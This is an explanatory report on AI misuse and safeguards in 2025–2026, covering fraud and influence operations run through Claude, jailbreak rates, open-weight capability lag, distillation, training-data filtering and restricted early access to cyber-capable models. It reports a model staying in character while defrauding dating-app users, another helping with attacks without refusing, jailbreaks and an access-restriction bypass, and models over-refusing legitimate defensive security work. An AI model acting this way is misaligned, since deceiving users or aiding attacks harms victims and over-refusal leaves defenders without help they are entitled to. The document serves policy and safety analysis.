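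Influence operations achieved less. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on the social network X posted comments to promote them. Hardly any real readers responded. The operation in the Central African Republic reached more people because it had a radio station that broadcast its material every day. Claude refused the operator's most dangerous request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator used anonymous sources instead.

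Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio defrauded users of its dating apps by having Claude play more than 4,700 invented people. These personas exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep talking and believed that everyone on the apps was human. The studio hired real people for video calls, which Claude couldn't do. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and neither the payments nor the deception appeared in the conversations. In a few conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

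### How far to trust the companies' reports

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, a North Korean employment fraud, and ransomware that a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling. That November, the company documented a suspected state-sponsored group whose AI carried out attacks largely by itself. By September 2026, it had found criminals and lone activists using the same method and had added conventional weapons as a new category of misuse. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now stand out for how they orchestrate AI through the stages of an attack rather than for their technical skill.

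OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports less dramatic cases. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) deals mostly with romance scams, other fraud and covert influence campaigns. Offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and some use several companies' models at different stages. Its earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a crime network, apparently based in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing scams more efficient.

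OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings differ less than they seem to, since both companies mostly found people using AI to commit familiar crimes with less effort. Anthropic's more striking examples often involve its programming agent, and they date from six months after OpenAI's February report.

Neither company's reports show how common misuse is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. More importantly, a company can describe only the cases it caught, whether those were nearly all the misuse on its platform or a tenth of it. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity expert David Stiefel finds it most encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts it describes, but this doesn't show how much misuse Anthropic missed.

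Companies also have an interest in looking vigilant, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. A few details have independent support. Microsoft published its own account in July 2026 of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that the Russian spies used, and All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the operation in the Central African Republic. A better measure would be the time from an offender's first harmful request to the ban, for every case in a year. It would show whether detection was getting faster, though it would still leave out offenders nobody found.

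### Are safeguards getting stronger?

The clearest evidence of progress comes from tests of prompt injection, in which attackers give a model text designed to get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that the attacks' success rate fell somewhat across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The figures come from the developers, and the models are now more than a year old.

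An attacker who has a 50% chance of getting past a model's refusals within ten tries is less likely to succeed if the provider notices the failures and bans the account. If the tries are independent, each one works about 6.7% of the time. Suppose each failed try has a 20% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is then about 26%, but it rises to 78% with five accounts used one after another. On these assumptions, making it hard to open another account improves safety as much as making the model better at refusing.

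A more recent test, in spring 2026, was less reassuring. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, covertly obtained from all four popular chatbots they tried information that could help someone plan an attack, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the chatbots. GAO also did not measure whether a chatbot helps more than an ordinary web search.

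International Business Times' *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) also reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. OpenAI later repeated the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and got more refusals and safer answers, though the auditors didn't verify this. Safeguards may well have improved since the spring, but the evidence comes from OpenAI testing its own product on requests it had already seen.

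Outside testing can find weaknesses before criminals do. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unpublished prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without guardrails, according to the security news site CyberScoop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies' safety practices, credits OpenAI with strong external testing and urges Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. Because the index grades practices, a company's grade can rise without any fall in successful misuse.

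The evidence suggests that simple attacks on the best-protected models have become harder, but that a patient attacker could still get through in 2026. Bengio and colleagues also saw some evidence that getting around safeguards was becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

### A contest, with losses

So far this looks more like a continuing contest between misusers and providers than an erosion of beneficial uses. Misuse is frequent, but the provider can usually repair the hosted service by banning accounts and adjusting its classifiers. Hundreds of millions of people still use chatbots for letters and homework, and no case in Anthropic's report forced the company to withdraw a model. In the earlier arithmetic, this means a high repair rate, even if the erosion rate may also be high.

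However, repairing the service doesn't undo the harm to victims, such as the theft of records of political opinions. Detection can also come too late, which the inspectors' deadline for plutonium was meant to prevent. Some of the hackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and one group used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks.

Defences against misuse can also erode the benefits of AI. The 1.2 million false alarms in the example would include nurses asking about overdoses and novelists plotting fictional murders. Monitoring works better if the company keeps everyone's conversations for longer, but thieves and governments might want those records. Anthropic already restricts a wide range of biological questions on its recent models, including ones that ordinary researchers ask. If companies add restrictions after each new scandal and never remove the useless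 ones, honest users will gradually lose some of the technology's benefits.

Whether safeguards keep up with misuse depends mostly on how much harm an undetected offender can do. Police can deal with twelve romance fraudsters, but twelve people with expert help in making weapons could cause a catastrophe. If the harm one undetected person can do doubles every year, the company has to halve the number it misses every year to keep the total harm steady. A company that catches 99% of offenders today would need to catch about 99.999% after ten years. No published evidence suggests that safeguards are improving at close to that pace, though nobody has shown that the potential harm is doubling every year.

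A company can monitor and stop misuse only while offenders need its servers, and some already need them less. A Chinese military-industrial researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences also ran another model on an internal network. Mali's intelligence service has a phone-surveillance platform that a consultant wrote using Claude. The platform runs entirely on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the consultant's account.

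## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes its model's weights (the trained parameters) has no more control over any user than Anthropic has over Mali's surveillance platform. The developer can't see what people ask the model, ban those who abuse it, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards this loss of control as permanent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can remove the trained refusals, share copies of the model and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

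Even a copy with its refusals intact protects less than a hosted model. The attacker in the earlier example got past the refusals in 6.7% of tries, and the risk of a ban limited the total chance of success to about 26%. On a private copy, nobody counts the failures or bans the attacker, so the chance that at least one of fifty tries succeeds is about 97%.

An open-weight model stays available permanently after release, and how much harm it can do depends on its capabilities. Nobody can recall a weak model from 2023, but it gives a criminal little that newer tools don't. Releasing a model that could guide an amateur through making a weapon would be more serious, because the mistake would be almost impossible to undo.

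### What open weights offer

The housing office could gain a good deal from an open-weight model. If it ran the assistant on the city's own computers, the newcomers' letters would never reach an AI company. The company could not retire a model that the staff had tested and come to rely on, and a new owner could not change the terms. But the city would lose the company's monitoring, and a national government could still order it to hand over the letters.

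Open models also tend to be cheap. AISI put the cost of one long test run at about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At list prices, the same run cost about $46 on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Open models also help researchers, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires direct access to the weights.

The political argument for open weights is that if a few companies hold all the best models, they and their governments decide who may use them. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. They argue that people with a near-monopoly on AGI could take control of everyone else, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power. They also point out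 that if many people had access, any of them could try to subjugate the rest. Open weights therefore reduce the danger of a monopoly but increase the danger from widespread access. They also spread power unevenly, since the owner of a data centre can run thousands of copies and most people can run only a small model.

### Meta's models from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta has changed its release policy several times, but the changes have not affected models it had already released. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's 2022 OPT models as open for non-commercial use only. Llama 2 (July 2023), Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) had downloadable weights and a licence that restricted some uses. Meta then withheld the weights of Muse Spark, released in April 2026, and offered access through its own servers.

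Use restrictions in a licence mainly deter people who fear a lawsuit. If Meta finds out that a company has broken the terms of its Llama licence, it can sue. But it can't shut out anonymous users by closing their accounts, because they don't need accounts to run the model, and a foreign army has little reason to worry about an American licence. Even if Meta changed its policy completely, users would keep every copy of Llama they had already downloaded.

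Keeping Muse Spark on Meta's servers also did little to limit how capable a model other people could download. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Twelve days after Muse Spark's release, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6. That model scores 151.6, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

Other developers offer both hosted and open-weight models. Google hosts Gemini and publishes the weights of its Gemma models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched the hosted GPT-5, which scores about nine points higher. A company can thus support open research while keeping control of its most capable model.

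### The lag as a schedule

The capability lag is the time a capability takes to reach a freely available model after it first appears in a restricted one. To measure it, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

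This method favors open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model's main score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, falls between GPT-5, then eight months old, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

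AISI tested models' skill at computer attacks with 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and with attacks on simulated networks. One of the network attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the closed model Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the short tasks. On the network attacks it matched Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, but it gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders. Safeguards barely hindered the tests of the open models.

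AISI warns against inferring the lag for other capabilities from these results. The results also don't show whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that AISI saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release but still well behind the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and helped with attacks without refusing.

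More recent estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
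| AISI, open models of April to June 2026 | Cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates are all under a year, but they show no clear trend. The general lag grew slightly while AISI's cyber lag shrank, and differences of a month or two between separate tests mean little.

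The short, fairly steady lag between hosted and open models makes it possible to estimate roughly when open models will gain a restricted capability. If a hosted model first shows a dangerous skill in January and the lag is four to seven months, an open model will probably have the skill between May and August. Even if the provider caught every offender on its own service, it would only delay the misuse by that long, though the delay would give defenders time to prepare. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that they matched the best models from a year or less before.

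The delay also does little to reduce the danger at any given moment. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the harm one person can do with the best model doubles every year. Someone whose open model is six months behind can then do about 70% as much harm as someone with unrestricted use of the best one.

Open models could still catch up with the frontier later than expected. Some developer has to be able to afford the next model and choose to publish it, and a sudden jump at the frontier may take longer to match than steady progress. But by October 2026, open models were already capable of serious attacks. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

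### Copying abilities through a model's answers

Developers that are behind can also catch up through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same without the weights if it collects enough answers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report on misuse described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and said the company had used Claude's written-out reasoning to help train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges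 a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, too many for a person typing questions but unremarkable for a company's software.

Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning ability carries over. Claude's safeguards do not carry over, and three of the accused companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish the weights of leading models. Abilities that Anthropic sells under supervision may therefore end up in models that no one supervises.

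Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its report doesn't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from Claude and how much from their developers' work. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up trying to extract cyber skills from the better-protected Fable and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic saw no attempts on its restricted Mythos models. This suggests that restrictions can slow the copying and may lengthen the lag, though they would also burden honest customers.

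### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Safeguards that developers add after training mostly hide a model's knowledge without deleting it, so a little further training can bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To build the filter, they used another AI model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. They then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the final stage to restore flagged documents that were harmless. The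 classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The team then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology exam used as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The exam is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

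On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense outside biology. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, the filter was less effective than circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts how a model internally processes dangerous subjects.

The filter's main advantage was that its effects were harder to undo with further training. The researchers trained the models for up to 10,000 more steps, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. Harmless further training also undid circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models. This matters because a company that adapts an open model to its own business could otherwise disable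 a safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many. The attempt took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so anyone able to do that could probably train for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and exams cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

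The filtered models had a more basic weakness, which is that they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and they did well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text. The researchers note that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help. That is reassuring if the model is weak, but less so if it can understand a difficult paper better than its user can.

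The experiment is also far from a real release. The models were small, handled only text, weren't trained as chatbots and couldn't compete with other open models of their size. An exam doesn't measure whether someone could make a weapon. The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this didn't convincingly improve on filtering and sometimes raised the models' scores.

Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents. Experiments with filtering toxic and generally harmful text have been much less successful, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that harmful behaviour of this kind doesn't depend on rare knowledge. If they are right, filtering won't prevent romance scams or propaganda. It would probably do little against computer attacks either, since much of the necessary skill is ordinary programming.

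*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) extends the method by removing only the harmful parts of a document, which avoids losing the good text around them. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by actively suppressing a subject throughout training, using medical text as the unwanted knowledge. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training text as a model trained with filtering alone. The result is promising, but the model was even smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

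*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences but recommends combining it with others, partly because researchers don't yet know which training content produces which capabilities. A study of filtering in biological design models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), still calls robust protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem. Filtering protects the public only if every leading open developer uses it, because an attacker can choose a model trained without it.

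### How much risk does one more open model add?

People who favour open release compare each new model with what criminals can already use. Hosted chatbots gave government auditors material for attack plans, search engines find much of the same information, and earlier open models are already on many computers. If a new model adds little to these, withholding it gives up the benefits and prevents little harm.

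They also argue that open models help defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and says the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly. He argues that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics within a week.

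A security team with its own copy of a strong open-weight model can work without sending its secrets to a supplier or waiting for permission. But the benefit to defenders depends on how fast ordinary organisations install security fixes, and an attacker needs only one that is slow. Attackers have an even greater advantage with biological weapons, because a population's immune systems can't be updated like software.

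When developers compare each release only with existing tools, they can miss how much successive releases add together. Llama 2's largest version scores 113 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6, released less than three years later, scores 152. Each developer along the way could truthfully have said that its model added little to those already available, even though the combined increase was large. Because nobody can recall these models, each release also raises the baseline for judging the next.

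A developer that holds a model back for six months of testing can usually still release it afterwards, whereas releasing it too early can't be undone. This favours delay when a model might cross a threshold for mass harm, but not for the many models that clearly fall short of it. Permanent delay could give a few companies control over the technology, which would also be hard to reverse. The first release to offer a seriously dangerous capability deserves the most caution, and any leading open developer could make it without the others' consent.

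## Giving defenders first access to cyber-capable models

A developer that delays a model's general release can let selected people use it first. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026 with models unusually good at breaking into computers. They gave early access to organisations that run or maintain important software, so that those organisations could find and fix vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) before criminals had equally good tools.

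### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* helps explain why the company didn't offer it to everyone. AISI judged the model more capable than earlier ones, especially at multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

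By May, a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so AISI couldn't determine whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems, a limit Quinn emphasises in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*

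In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

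On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best cyber tools. The roughly 200 partners were at most about a thousandth of that number.

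Members of a private online forum got around the access restrictions on Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup, according to Fortune (2026). The members reportedly used the model regularly but not for attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

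The reports describe access to the model, not theft of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off that access. But access becomes harder to control as more defenders receive it, because every new partner brings employees and contractors who might give an outsider access. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance a year of this happening, the chance of it happening at least once in a year would be about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200.

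### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stricter ones, went to the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off every user because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of American export-control law on AI models themselves rather than on chips.

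The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and every one it tried could produce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order took little away from attackers, while defenders lost all access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

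Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, which left outsiders unable to judge the government's case. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as a failure. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within that margin, and Anthropic classed Amazon's method as minor. It proposed that the industry score jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack and how easy they are to obtain.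 Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The company was already keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. These safeguards therefore reduced convenience and privacy for honest users.

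On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

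Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that only ten days before the controls, President Trump signed an executive order to set up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. Because the company can cut off a hacker's access, the government was also able to cut off hundreds of millions of users on a Friday evening.

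### OpenAI's terms for Astra

OpenAI runs its own access programme for defenders, called Daybreak. In August 2026 it added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had found that the leading models refused their legitimate work too often. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the new model, part of a tier called Daybreak Red, can look for unknown flaws and combine several into a working attack.

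Some approved security firms use these models on behalf of clients. Depending on the job, OpenAI may require identity checks, agreed limits on what the firm tests, logging and human oversight. Clients receive the findings but not access to the model, so a water company without a security team could benefit without becoming another place from which access could leak.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

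OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber functions and planned to extend access later through another tier, Daybreak Blue. The testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them, according to Fortune (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the group includes any hospitals or small utilities.

For everyone else, OpenAI relied on refusals, classifiers and monitoring. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed about a fifth as often. The other safeguards matter because, with refusals alone, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries. OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work.

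### The adaptation buffer

The benefit of early access depends on how defenders use the time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee that AI will have a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available.

Toner proposes the buffer as a more realistic goal than keeping such capabilities from criminals forever. The best models cost more and more to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a small nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large plot are enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would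 become less effective.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Governments could then use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, fund defensive tools and plan the recovery from a major attack. She doesn't claim this will always be enough, because a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive at once.

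In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. AISI's latest estimate was that open models trail closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months. Suppose a patch for a serious flaw is ready on the first day of defenders' access, and the share of systems without it halves every two months. Then 25% are unpatched after four months and about 9% after seven. If a million computers run the software, the extra three months protect about 160,000 of them. But if developers need three months to write the patch, only four of the seven months remain to install it, and 25% of the computers are still vulnerable at the end.

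Organisations also differ in how fast they install patches. Suppose that among four-fifths of systems, the unpatched share halves every month, while among the rest, in places such as hospitals and town halls, it takes a year to halve. Then 21% of all systems are still unpatched after four months and 14% after seven. By then, about 95% of the unpatched systems are in the slow group, so waiting longer helps much less. If money and technical help cut that group's halving time from a year to four months, about 7% of all systems would be unpatched after seven months instead of 14%.

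### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In practice, even writing the patches is slow. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the 62% rate holds for all 6,202, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

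| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Expected from the whole scan | about 3,900 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about one in seven of the serious flaws they knew about, and about 2% of the expected total. Across all severity levels, they had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that drew on Anthropic's data.

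These percentages partly reflect how early Anthropic took the count. By convention, developers have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic may also have missed patches released without a public notice. Serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time, and many were already dealing with large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

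Companies that fix their own code can patch vulnerabilities faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 with Claude Security, which used the publicly available Opus 4.7. This suggests that patching is limited mostly by a shortage of people with the time and authority to change the code, and exclusive access to a better model doesn't solve that.

A patch protects users only once they install it, and it can also show attackers where the flaw was. GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users had received them. Finding more flaws may therefore put people who update late in more danger for a while, even though it makes the software safer for everyone who updates promptly.

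### Does better AI favour attack or defence?

The answer can change as the tools improve. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and attackers and defenders have equally good tools, so each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use an average of 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws, the ones they find and defenders miss. If defenders fix only one in seven of the flaws they find, as open-source maintainers had by late May, the average is 100 × p × (1 − p/7).

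| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix one in seven |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 46 |
| 90% | 9 | 78 |
| 99% | 1 | 85 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later, because eventually both sides find almost the same flaws. If defenders fix only one in seven, every improvement in the tools helps attackers. A head start for defenders makes a large difference if fixes keep up with discovery. For example, out of 100 flaws, attackers who find 50% can use 25 if defenders also find 50%, but only 5 if defenders already find 90%. Real software is more complicated, because new code brings new flaws and an attacker may need only one.

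The computer scientist Boaz Barak expects defence to win in the long run. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he attributes much of today's poor software security to economics. Software companies earn money from new features, while others often bear the cost of security flaws. If AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. AI may eventually also make it practical to prove mathematically that large programs behave as intended, which now takes a great deal of work.

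Barak notes that many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff to install patches and watch their networks. He expects AI agents to do this work cheaply around the clock. Attackers can trick these agents too, but he thinks agents and people together could be more secure than either alone, because they make different mistakes. He concludes that helping defenders deserves at least as much effort as blocking attackers.

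Barak's argument is weakest for the next few years, because hospitals adapt more slowly than ransomware gangs, and he acknowledges that attackers may adopt AI earlier. Software could therefore become much safer over a decade, but the organisations slowest to adapt could suffer worse attacks in the meantime. Most of them could restore their computers afterwards, but patients could die while a hospital's systems were down.

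### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Patching is a form of adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, defines as reducing the harm a capability does while taking as given that the capability exists and who has it. The paper divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Glasswing's limits on access apply at the second stage, and adaptation applies at the last three.

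One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some attacks by making employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also put misleading documents among the real ones to limit the damage if the criminal still gets in, since a buyer of the stolen files won't know which to trust. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the remedies include backup systems, rapid repair plans and compensation for victims.

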